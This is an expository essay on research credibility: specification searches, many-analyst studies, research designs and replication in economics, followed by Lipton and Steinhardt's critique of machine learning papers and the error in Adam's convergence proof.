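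Only one of the 59 variables passed the test: the share of the population that is Confucian, which he thought mostly identified the fast-growing economies of East Asia. He also tested one of his three fixed variables, a country's income in 1960, and it failed even though it had been significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

Sala-i-Martin preferred to look at all the estimates for each variable, giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. He considered a variable strongly related to growth if at least 95% of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero. Of the 59 variables, 21 met this standard, including the rule of law and investment in equipment, but government spending and inflation did not.

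He admitted that good fit can mislead, because a variable that growth affects may fit well for the wrong reason. When he weighted all the regressions equally, four of the 21 dropped below 95%. Averaging also doesn't help if every regression leaves out the same important cause, which is Ericsson's second problem on a larger scale.

Steel and Ley (1999), in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, weighted each model by its probability given the data, and their results broadly supported Sala-i-Martin's optimism. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, replied that one regression was enough if the researcher started with all the variables and simplified properly. Their software did this within 15 minutes of when they received the data. McAleer, Pagan and Volker had recommended a similar approach in 1985, so after about two decades economists still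 had no agreed way to choose a regression.

### Many teams, one question

All these methods vary only the choices that one researcher thinks of varying. A many-analyst study gives the same data and question to independent teams and compares their answers. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner et al., 2025), the largest such study in applied microeconomics, had 146 teams estimate how much DACA, an American immigration policy, raised the probability that eligible people worked full-time. DACA protects from deportation some people who arrived in the country illegally as children, and lets them work.

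Each team did the task three times. In the first round, the teams could choose almost everything except the source of the data. In the second, the organisers specified which people to compare, and in the third they also supplied a cleaned dataset. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Round | Middle half of estimates | Median | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few restrictions | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.0 | 78% |
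| 2. Specified comparison | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.2 | 60% |
| 3. Cleaned data as well | 3.1 to 5.8 | 5.0 | 64% |

Most teams agreed that the effect was positive, which is more agreement than Leamer found in the murder data. But in the first round, the 75th-percentile estimate was more than three times the 25th-percentile estimate, and estimates ranged from −4.9 to 66 points. The spread was smallest in the third round, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant.

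The choice of controls, Leamer's main concern, had little effect on the estimates here. The teams used 333 different sets of controls across 435 submissions, and 64% of submissions had a set that nobody else chose. How a control entered the formula made more difference. For example, a team could treat age as a straight-line effect or allow a separate effect for each year of age.

Data preparation also mattered. In the second round, only 20% to 25% of the teams exactly followed the organisers' definition of the eligible group. Some of the errors were small, such as including people who were 16 when they arrived when the rule said under 16. Extreme bounds calculated from any one team's dataset would have missed these differences. Exchanging peer reviews with another team had no consistent effect on the results, and a researcher's experience did not predict the estimate.

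The organisers paid people for finishing, whatever they found, so the teams had no obvious reason to prefer a particular answer. The spread in their estimates is therefore evidence of honest disagreement, not of specification searches. But it also shows how much a search could change the result, since someone who wanted an estimate of 1.5 or of 5 could probably get either with choices a referee would find reasonable.

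Other fields have had similar results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams reached widely varying estimates on one question about immigration. Such studies take a lot of labor, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that one in finance took about 27 person-years. Both papers use AI agents instead. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the researchers varied the language model and the wording of its instructions, and had a separate AI auditor discard analyses with clear errors. The remaining estimates still ranged from negative to positive.

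AI analysts make it much easier to produce the map from assumptions to conclusions that Leamer asked for. They also make it easier to run thousands of analyses in private and publish only one.

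## Research design in economics after Leamer

Leamer wanted economists to report how their conclusions changed with their assumptions. Most applied economists instead looked for situations in which something close to chance, such as a lottery, a rule or a cutoff, decided who received a treatment. Economists call this source of variation a research design. With a good design, the choice of controls matters much less, because the treated and untreated groups were alike to begin with.

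### A training programme with a known answer

One reason for the change was LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), which checked economists' methods against the result of a randomised trial. In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects 9 to 18 months of paid work. Its administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place. LaLonde found that the men who got one earned an average of $5,976 in 1978, against $5,090 for the men who didn't, so the estimated effect was $886. For women it was $851.

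LaLonde then analyzed the data as if there had been no trial. He kept the trainees, set aside the randomly chosen control group, and drew comparison groups from two national surveys, as economists usually had to. Citing Leamer, he also varied the regression to see how much the estimate changed.

LaLonde's estimate of the effect of training changed a great deal with the controls he used. Men in one survey earned far more than the trainees, so a simple comparison implied that training had cut earnings by $8,870. Controlling for age, schooling and race reduced the apparent loss to $4,416. When he controlled for everything he could observe, including earlier earnings, training still seemed to cut the trainees' earnings by $805 a year.

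LaLonde considered the objection that a competent economist would have tested the estimates and thrown out the bad ones. One natural test, now called a placebo test, is to apply the method to earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. This test exposed many of the bad estimates, but one comparison group of women from the surveys passed. Its members had earned about as much as the trainees in 1975, and changing the regression hardly affected the estimated effect, which was still about $2,100 higher than the trial's.

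In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would be in the programme. They then compared trainees with survey members who had similar scores and discarded everyone else. Their estimates came close to the experimental result.

Their success has limits. Imbens and Xu (2024) re-analysed the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* and found that various modern methods give similar answers once the comparison group resembles the trainees. But placebo tests on earnings before the programme generally still fail, which suggests that the groups differ in some way the data don't record.

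### Four research designs

In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that better research design was taking the con out of econometrics. They agreed with Leamer about the state of the field in 1983, but credited its improvement mostly to good designs and little to the kind of sensitivity analysis he had proposed. Most of the research they had in mind used one of four designs.

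The simplest design is random assignment, which the training programme used. It makes the groups similar on average in every respect, including motivation and other unmeasured traits. The average 1975 earnings of LaLonde's two groups of men were within $39 of each other. Chance can still leave the groups somewhat different. The standard error of the estimated effect for men was $476, so the trial could not quite rule out an effect of zero.

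An instrumental variable changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a lottery offers training places, and 60% of winners and 20% of losers end up in training. If winners earn $200 more on average, and the offer affects earnings only by leading people to train, then training raised average earnings by $200 ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = $500 for the people whose decision depended on the offer. The division also magnifies any error from assuming that the offer has no other effect on earnings. If winning also improved people's mood and this raised their earnings by $20, the estimate would be $50 too high. If the offer had raised participation by only 2 percentage points, the same $20 would make the estimate $1,000 too high.

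Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff in a rule. If a college gives scholarships to applicants who score 80 or more, those who score 79 and 80 are probably much alike, so a jump in later earnings at 80 is likely to be the effect of the scholarship. The researcher has to choose how far from the cutoff to look. Suppose earnings rise by $200 for each point of the score. Comparing everyone within five points on either side would show a gap of about $1,000 even if the scholarship did nothing. Researchers can adjust for the slope or use a narrower window, but a narrower window contains fewer people. The design also fails if applicants can fine-tune their scores to land just above the cutoff.

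Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed. In LaLonde's data, for example, the comparison can use four numbers, the average earnings of the male trainees and of men in one of the surveys, each before and after the training.

| | 1975 | 1978 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $3,066 | $5,976 | +$2,910 |
| Men in the survey | $13,650 | $14,846 | +$1,196 |

The trainees' earnings rose by $1,714 more than the survey men's, and this difference is the estimated effect. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the programme both groups' earnings would have risen by the same amount. The survey men started out much richer, but this does not violate the assumption.

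The trial shows that this assumption was false. Men in its control group received no training, yet their earnings rose from $3,027 to $5,090, a gain of $2,063. People tend to apply for such programmes after a spell of low earnings, and part of their recovery would have happened without training. The control group's earnings fell to $2,121 in 1976 before rising. If LaLonde uses the control group's gain instead of the survey men's, the estimate becomes $847, close to the trial's $886. Nobody could have discovered the problem from the four numbers alone, but an economist might have suspected it because younger workers' earnings usually rise faster and the trainees were younger. Allowing for age reduced the estimate from $1,714 to $195.

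Angrist and Pischke also used Leamer's own example, the death penalty, to show the value of research design. They cited John Donohue and Justin Wolfers's comparison of murder rates in the United States and Canada, which executed nobody after 1962. The two rates rose and fell together for decades, including the years when American executions stopped and then resumed. The comparison does not rule out a small deterrent effect, but readers can see what it depends on without following an argument about dozens of controls.

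### Replies from Leamer and Sims

Several replies appeared alongside Angrist and Pischke's article. In one, *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*, Leamer (2010) wrote that his first reaction was "Wow!", but that on reflection he might have been overcome with irrational exuberance. He accepted that planned and accidental experiments help, but argued that they don't remove the need for sensitivity analysis. "Asymptopia" is his name for an imaginary place where data are unlimited and statistical guarantees hold exactly. Real experiments are finite, and an effect in one setting may not carry over to another.

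The training data illustrate his second point. Dehejia and Wahba used only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, about 62% of LaLonde's male trainees. These men had more often been out of work, and the trial's estimate for them was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure. Both estimates come from random assignment. A government deciding whether to fund a similar programme would still need evidence from outside the trial to judge which group its own applicants resembled.

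In *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science*, Sims (2010) said that "natural" experiments are not experiments, and called them "rhetorical devices" that researchers often use to avoid hard problems of inference. He granted that the designs can be useful when applied well, but said that Angrist and Pischke claimed too much for them. He particularly objected to their remarks on macroeconomics, his own field, where economists have to advise on interest rates even though central banks do not set them at random.

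LaLonde's results favour Angrist and Pischke where the choice is between a good design and a regression with many controls. The results don't help with the questions Sims cared about, for which no good design exists. Economists can decline to answer those questions or answer them with models whose assumptions they can't fully test. If they use such models, to be honest they should show how their conclusions depend on the assumptions, as Leamer recommended in 1983.

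### Designs as badges

Sims's phrase "rhetorical devices" describes a risk close to mathiness. The name of a research design can persuade readers that a comparison is fair when the author has given little reason to think so. The calculation with LaLonde's four numbers is a difference-in-differences, and an author could truthfully call it that in an abstract. Readers can infer from the label which assumption the estimate needs, but the author still has to defend that assumption.

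Even economists who took parallel trends seriously made a mistake that went largely unnoticed for years. Governments often introduce a policy at different dates in different places, and economists usually analysed such cases with a two-way fixed effects regression. This removes each place's average and each year's average, then measures how the outcome moves with the policy. With two groups and one starting date, it gives the same answer as the simple calculation above. Andrew Goodman-Bacon's *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) showed that with several starting dates, the regression gives a weighted average of many such calculations, some of which use places that already have the policy as the comparison group.

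Suppose a programme raises monthly earnings by $100 in its first year and $400 in its second. East starts it in year 2 and West in year 3. Without the programme, earnings would stay at $1,000 in both places.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,400 |
| West | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Between years 1 and 2, East gains $100 and West gains nothing, so the estimate is +$100, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, West starts the programme and gains $100. East is now the comparison group, but its earnings rise by $300 because the programme is still taking effect there. This calculation gives $100 − $300 = −$200. The regression weights the two calculations equally here, so its estimate is −$50. The programme actually raised earnings wherever and whenever it ran, by an average of $200.

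The usual remedy is to compare each place only with places that have not yet started. In the example, this gives the correct figure of +$100 but no estimate for the programme's second year, when no places are left for comparison. Andrew Baker, David Larcker and Charles Wang (2022) applied such remedies to published results in finance and accounting, and in many cases the estimates changed substantially.

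The algebra of the old regression was correct, but users called its coefficient "the effect of the policy", which is accurate only under conditions that most of them had not checked. Romer would not count this slippage between a symbol and a word as mathiness, because it was an honest mistake. It spread partly because both authors and referees found the method's name reassuring.

### How often each design goes with a search

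Research designs also differ in how many choices they leave to researchers. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes looked for signs of p-hacking, meaning specification searches and similar practices that push a result past the threshold for statistical significance. They collected 21,740 test results from 684 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018.

A result's z-statistic is its estimate divided by its standard error, and the conventional threshold for significance at the 5% level is 1.96. If researchers did not search for significant results and journals did not favour them, roughly as many results should fall just below the threshold as just above it. Brodeur and colleagues counted the results within 10% of the threshold on either side. Instrumental variable studies had 18% more significant than insignificant results, difference-in-differences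 studies had 25% more, and regression discontinuity studies had 3% more. Randomised trials had fewer significant than insignificant results.

They also estimated what the whole distribution would look like without any distortion. By that estimate, about 16% of the results that should have been insignificant in instrumental variable studies appeared as significant, compared with 1.5% in randomised trials. The results for instrumental variables held up when they allowed for differences between fields and journals, while those for difference-in-differences became weaker.

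The weaker finding was that difference-in-differences results bunch at the 5% level, and this bunching shrank when Sebastian Kranz and Peter Pütz adjusted the data for rounding. A published estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a ratio of exactly 2, even if the unrounded ratio was 1.8. Kranz and Pütz confirmed the other results. In a reply also called *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) accepted this and called the difference-in-differences result their "shakiest finding".

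The bunching does not show whether authors or editors caused it. Authors may search until they find a significant result, or they may set aside insignificant ones. Editors may also be more willing to accept a null result when it comes from a trial. Brodeur and colleagues compared published articles with their earlier working papers and found no meaningful difference, so the distortion mostly existed before journals asked for revisions.

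Some of the evidence from Brodeur and colleagues does point to choices that authors made. Economists usually check whether an instrument affects the treatment strongly enough, and a common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be above 10. Far more articles than expected report values just over 10. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study by Alwyn Young of 1,359 instrumental variable regressions in 31 published papers, in which more than half of the significant results depended on one or two unusual observations or groups of observations. An instrument can therefore also give a false appearance of rigor, since a paper can pass the customary check even when its results depend on a handful of data points.

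These figures partly support Angrist and Pischke, because the designs that leave researchers the least discretion had the least bunching. But their revolution also included instrumental variables, and Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that the problem was shrinking over time or was smaller in the five most prestigious journals.

### Rerunning published studies

Counting z-statistics reveals a pattern across a literature but can't identify the faulty papers. Identifying them requires obtaining the data and redoing the work. The Institute for Replication, which Brodeur founded, organises this on a large scale, partly through one-day events where small teams each re-examine a recent article. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers the first 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. All appeared in 2022 or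 2023 in journals that require authors to share data and code.

Using the authors' materials, the teams could reproduce the published results in 85% of cases. In the rest, the code or data were incomplete, the code failed, or it gave inconsistent results. The teams then made reasonable changes to the analysis and recorded whether significant results stayed significant with the same sign.

| What the teams changed | Share still significant | Re-analyses |
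|---|---|---|
| All changes | 72% | 2,695 |
| Control variables | 78% | 973 |
| Which observations to include | 64% | 966 |
| How to measure the outcome | 45% | 96 |
| New data | 87% | 370 |

The rate was 71% for economics alone. Leamer had worried most about controls, but results were more sensitive to the choice of observations. The figure for the outcome measure comes from only 96 re-analyses.

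Losing significance is a mild kind of failure, since a fall in the z-statistic from 2.0 to 1.9 is enough. The median re-analysis gave an effect 99% as large as the original, and about 7% of re-analyses reversed the sign. However, the published results had a spike just above the significance threshold that the re-analyses lacked, as one would expect if authors or journals had favoured significant results.

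The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, and in 26% of those in economics. Some did not affect the conclusions, but others were serious, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable with the wrong labels. Referees rarely see the code, so they had little chance of catching these errors.

Brodeur et al. consider their sample highly selective and think it probably overstates reproducibility, since many journals don't enforce data sharing. More experienced teams also found lower robustness, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems. Teams could instead have understated robustness by looking for ways to make a result disappear, but the institute told them this was not the goal, and only 3.6% said they had picked an article because they doubted its main results.

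These checks test the choices made within a design much better than they test the design itself. A re-analysis that keeps the same comparison group will reproduce the bias if the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends. LaLonde could measure that bias only because he had the trial's results to compare against.

Checking on this scale also takes a lot of labour, and teams spent an average of 13 working days on each report. Xu and Yang developed an AI-assisted system, described in *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), that retrieves a paper's data and code, rebuilds the software it needs, runs the code and compares the output with the published regression tables. They applied it to 384 studies from the three leading political science journals.

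## Lipton and Steinhardt's reading of machine learning papers

Machine learning researchers can usually change one part of a system, retrain it and see what happens, while economists often have to wait for a lottery or a cutoff to separate cause from correlation. In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt complained that many machine learning authors skip these experiments and rely on stories, theorems or suggestive names. They sorted the failures into four patterns: speculation written as explanation, failure to identify the source of gains, mathiness, and misuse of language.

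### The quarrel over alchemy

Half a year earlier, two prominent researchers had quarrelled in public about rigor in the field. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. He said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017), meaning that researchers had collected many tricks that worked well but that they barely understood.

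Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought demands for theory had done damage. Neural networks came with no guarantee that training would succeed, so for more than ten years most researchers abandoned them for methods they could prove things about. He compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

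Rahimi had not proposed rejecting methods that lack theorems, though LeCun's history is a good argument against doing so. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that by rigor they mostly meant better experiments. They also corrected their own talk, in which one example of unstable training had come from a software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and made the program divide by zero.

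### Guesses and their labels

Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of speculation written as explanation is the claim that batch normalization, a popular training technique, works by reducing "internal covariate shift". The technique's inventors did not define that term precisely enough to test the claim. The other examples come from Steinhardt's own work. In a 2017 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room, but they ran no experiment that varied the number of features. In 2015 he attributed results to a lack of "coverage", which he never defined. Lipton and Steinhardt recall being reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

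Lipton and Steinhardt's model of good practice is the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. The paper speculates at length that dropout resembles sexual reproduction, but it does so in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding. Yoshua Bengio was similarly careful in a practical guide to training networks, where he wrote that his recommendations "should be challenged" and often lacked formal validation.

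Labeling speculation takes an author almost no effort, but it requires admitting that nobody has tested part of the explanation. Later authors can also drop the label when they repeat the idea.

### Where the gains come from

In 2018, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. They found that the gains came from better tuning. When they tuned all the designs with equal care, a plain LSTM, a type of network hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

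An ablation can reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a team adds a layer to a network, also trains it for longer, and reports that accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 80% |
| New layer only | 81% |
| Longer training only | 85% |
| Both changes | 85% |

The new layer contributes nothing once the network trains for longer, but a reader who sees only the first and last rows will probably credit the layer.

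Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If the new layer alone had also reached 85%, removing either change would make no difference, and the team might conclude that neither matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against another common mistake, running the ablation only once and under a single condition. A part that helps on average but does harm in rare cases would then look fine.

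Lipton and Steinhardt say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and they recommend studying a system's errors. Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning inspected a reading comprehension test built from news stories. A system could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence. Only 2% required several sentences, and the remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors.

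Reviewers can discourage padding by asking whether they might have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. By this test, a paper that presents one simple idea and two negative results is better than a paper that combines three ideas without ablations, even if both report the same gain.

Lipton and Steinhardt's case is strongest for this pattern because other researchers have rerun the experiments. The pattern has also persisted. *Position*, a 2025 proposal for a refutations track, describes a 2024 paper that claimed to beat a widely used training algorithm, which had been badly tuned for the comparison. The researcher who noticed wrote about it only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication.

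AI models may be able to help reviewers here. *AblationBench* (2025) describes a test in which a model read 21 papers only as far as the method section and proposed 105 ablations. Of these, 58 matched ablations the authors had run, and 7 others would have been valuable additions. All the papers included ablations, so the test gives little idea of what a model would find in papers without any.

### Three forms of mathiness

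The colleague who told Lipton to add equations was soberly describing how reviewing works, without endorsing it. The idea is familiar enough that Weiherer and Egger (2023) parodied it in *From Zero to Hero*, which is about software that makes every equation in a paper look harder. Neither the anecdote nor the parody is evidence that the trick works.

The first form of mathiness Lipton and Steinhardt describe is the spurious theorem. Steinhardt offers a 2015 paper he wrote with Percy Liang, in which a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the proposed algorithm but might have made the work look deeper. The other example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. It included a convergence theorem for a simpler class of problems, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that this paper showed the "ubiquity" of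 the issue, but one paper can't show that a problem is widespread.

Some claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal, such as the 2014 argument by Yann Dauphin and colleagues that saddle points, rather than local minima, are the main obstacle to training neural networks. Training resembles walking downhill in fog, where height stands for error. The walker may get stuck in a local minimum, a dip that isn't the lowest point, or slow down at a saddle point, which is flat but slopes downwards in some direction. A crude calculation makes the argument plausible. A flat point is a minimum only if the ground rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to rise or fall, 1 flat point in 4 would be a minimum in a network with two weights, and about 1 in a million in a network with twenty.

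As part of their evidence, Dauphin and colleagues cited a physics paper about random landscapes and wrote that in high dimensions the local minima probably all have an error "very close to that of the global minimum". This reads like a theorem, but Lipton and Steinhardt could not tell exactly what it meant. It might mean that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that the gap is small in typical cases. A gap that stayed at 3% however many dimensions there were would fit the second reading but not the first. The claim also depends on the assumption that a network's error behaves like a random landscape. Lipton and Steinhardt added that the broader point, that minima tend to have lower error than saddle points, was clearer and that Dauphin and colleagues had tested it.

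The third form is theory invoked too broadly, usually the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, it states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If a program must label two new photographs as "cat" or "dog", for example, and all four possible answers are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one label right on average. Authors cite the theorem to justify methods that come with no guarantees, but it does not rule guarantees out, because real problems are not all equally likely. If the program knows that both photographs show the same animal as one it has already seen labelled, it can copy that label and be right both times.

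Lipton and Steinhardt chose a 2013 tutorial by Léon Bottou and colleagues, on reasoning about what would have happened under different choices, as a counterexample. It covers a lot of mathematics and repeatedly connects it to practical problems. Lipton and Steinhardt also ask authors whether they would rely on their own explanations. This question can also expose a theorem included only to please reviewers, but it depends on the author's honesty, whereas anyone can run a missing ablation.

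### Names that claim too much

The complaint about language goes back to *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), which placed the field on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". According to a blog post by Paine (2009), McDermott ridiculed three mistakes that he admitted making himself. One was to act as if listing the faults of a program's first version amounted to having written the second, which discouraged others from writing it.

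McDermott called another of the mistakes the "wishful mnemonic", in a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question", and that the programmer is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested replacing such names with meaningless symbols to see whether the program still seems impressive. *Truly Part of You* quotes an example in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

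Lipton himself used "fear" to name a penalty for situations that a learning system predicts will soon end in disaster. The penalty is a reasonable thing to build, but described neutrally it is much less evocative. Lipton and Steinhardt also list "curiosity", "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior" as suggestive terms. They accept such names when authors qualify them properly. But once a suggestive word has a technical definition, later authors confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it.

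Claims of "human-level" performance cause similar trouble. In 2017 a team reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. Its program had low error on test images drawn from the same source as its training images, whereas dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes. Kaiming He and colleagues, by contrast, limited their claim of beating humans to one benchmark, ImageNet. Despite that paper's careful wording, journalists still wrote that image classifiers surpass human abilities.

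Mitchell extends McDermott's point to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. Her 2021 judgment that AI systems remained far from those general skills soon became outdated, but her point about names does not depend on it. If a model can now read well, the evidence is its results on many different tasks, not the name of a test.

Authors also overload words that already have a precise technical meaning. "Deconvolution" originally meant undoing a convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring values. A convolution that adds neighbours turns 1, 2, 4 into 3, 6, and deconvolution should recover 1, 2, 4. (This takes some extra information, since two sums don't determine three numbers.) In deep learning the word came to mean an operation that spreads each number back over the positions it came from, which gives 3, 9, 6, a list with the right length but the wrong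 values.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the term "suitcase words" for words that hold several meanings at once. Lipton argued in 2016 that "interpretability" is one, so researchers who seem to be debating it may mean different things by it. "Generalization" can mean doing well on new examples from the same source or doing well in a new setting, and people who confuse the two overestimate a system. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to an equation in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as single numbers.

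Neutral names are not always available. *AnthroScore* (2024) describes a double bind in which human-like metaphors for language models mislead people, but the models often work best when users address them in human-like ways. Even the term "machine learning" contains such a metaphor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends terms that describe a system's proven capabilities without implying anything about its nature. This is McDermott's advice in a form that readers can use, since an article full of labels like G1073 would be hard to read.

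### Whether the patterns are growing

Lipton and Steinhardt use the word "trends" in their title, but in the text they only "speculate" that the patterns are becoming more common. They follow their own advice by labeling this as speculation, though the title presents it as fact. They give no counts, and the examples they chose cannot show a trend.

The earlier complaints in Lipton and Steinhardt's paper fit a permanent problem at least as well as a growing one. Besides McDermott, they cite Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, who found in 1988 that AI researchers rarely published evaluations of performance. They also cite a 2009 study of search engines, which found that a long series of improvements over the same weak baselines added up to little. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the field's rapid growth had left too few experienced reviewers. That growth has continued, but it is not evidence that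 papers have become worse. *Position* reports that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, ten times as many as it received less than a decade earlier.

Readers of early drafts objected that a field may learn more by moving fast, even if its papers are messy. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that the breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition had combined several techniques without ablations, and that some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. They replied that most of their standards take only a few extra days to meet, and that researchers should break them if an idea can't otherwise be shared.

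The objectors also pointed to economics, where high standards can keep a paper in revision for years. That delay is a real drawback, and long review doesn't reliably prevent mathiness, since the articles Romer attacked had been through the same kind of process.

### What conferences have changed

Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to make room for critical writing. NeurIPS opened a track for position papers in 2025, and *NeurIPS 2025 Official Sharing*, a forum copy of the conference's report, lists 40 acceptances out of 496 submissions. When the track returned, NeurIPS (2026) began requiring authors to write these papers substantially themselves, because AI-generated text is "often slick" but can depart from what the author meant.

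In 2026 NeurIPS also asked authors in its main track to choose a type of contribution. The five types include "Negative Results", and one of the conference's model papers is a 2016 study, which Lipton and Steinhardt had praised, showing that networks can memorise randomly assigned labels. A separate track on evaluations and datasets welcomes critical analyses and does not require submissions to "beat a baseline".

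The new NeurIPS reviewing guidelines bear on mathiness less directly. Theory papers need no experiments, so theorists don't have to add them for show. These papers should explain the intuition and state the scope of their contribution. Most submissions, however, fall under the "General" type, where reviewers ask whether theory or experiments support the claims. A reviewer could use that question to reject a spurious theorem, but the guidelines don't mention the problem.

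Refuting a published paper also remains difficult. According to *Position*, the largest conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction. A refutation could qualify as a negative result in the 2026 scheme only if it were surprising and changed how people understand an important question, and many useful corrections don't meet that standard.

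Coretto suggests another division of labour, in which authors submit machine-checkable versions of their theorems and referees judge the statements. When he formalised some bounds from his own field, statistics, the proof checker accepted them although they "said almost nothing". Machine checking would at least give referees more time to look for empty or irrelevant theorems.

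## Theorems in machine learning that were wrong or did not apply

The paper that introduced Adam, the default algorithm for training neural networks, included the convergence theorem that Lipton and Steinhardt criticised. Other researchers have since found the error in the theorem's proof and built examples in which Adam fails to converge. They have also partly worked out when it does converge, which makes it possible to assess how much the error mattered.

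### What Adam does

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training data. An optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to reduce the loss. At each step, it calculates the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, on a batch of examples. Plain gradient descent then moves each weight downhill in proportion to its slope. If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.3.

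Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each weight:

m = β1 × (previous m) + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × (previous v) + (1 − β2) × g²

Here g is the latest gradient, so m averages recent gradients and v averages their squares. Adam then changes the weight by −α × m/√v, where α is the step size. It also corrects for the averages starting at zero and adds a tiny number to √v. The settings β1 and β2, which lie between 0 and 1, control how much weight each average gives to older values. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 and 0.999. Because of the division by √v, the size of a move doesn't depend on the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were ten times larger, m and √v would both be ten times larger, so the weight would move by the same amount.

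Kingma and Ba's theorem is about regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. It assumes that the losses are convex, so they have no dips other than the lowest one, that the gradients are bounded, and that the step size and β1 shrink over time. The theorem implies that regret after T steps grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. If regret were 10√T, for example, the average would be 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. Kingma and Ba called this comparable to the best known results for such problems.

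Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem for Adam assumes a convex loss, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. They acknowledged that the analysis did not apply to neural networks, but wrote that Adam often beat other methods in experiments. The theorem did fit one of their tests, a simple convex classifier trained with a shrinking step size, but all the support for Adam on neural networks came from experiments. The theorem is therefore spurious in the sense used earlier.

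### The counterexample

Adam's convergence theorem was also false. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) describes a simple problem on which Adam ends up at the worst possible answer. The paper won a best paper award in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and was revised in 2019.

The problem has a single weight, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x at one step and −x at each of the next two, and the cycle repeats. The losses in each cycle add up to x, so the best fixed choice is −1. Plain gradient descent finds this because it moves x by −3, +1 and +1 step sizes, which leaves x lower after every cycle.

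Reddi and colleagues set β1 to 0, so m is the latest gradient, and β2 to 0.1, so v depends mostly on the latest squared gradient. Once v starts repeating in a cycle, Adam moves as follows.

| Gradient | v | √v | Move, in step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.865 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.312 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.035 | +0.97 |

The large gradient inflates v just as Adam divides by √v, which cuts the most important move to about a third of its size. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large one has mostly decayed out of v. As a result, x moves by a net +0.68 step sizes per cycle and drifts up to +1. The loss there is 2 higher per cycle than at −1, so the average regret never falls below two thirds per step.

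The proof assumed that α/√v, the multiplier that converts a gradient into a step, never increases. In the table, it rises from 0.35α to 0.97α within a cycle.

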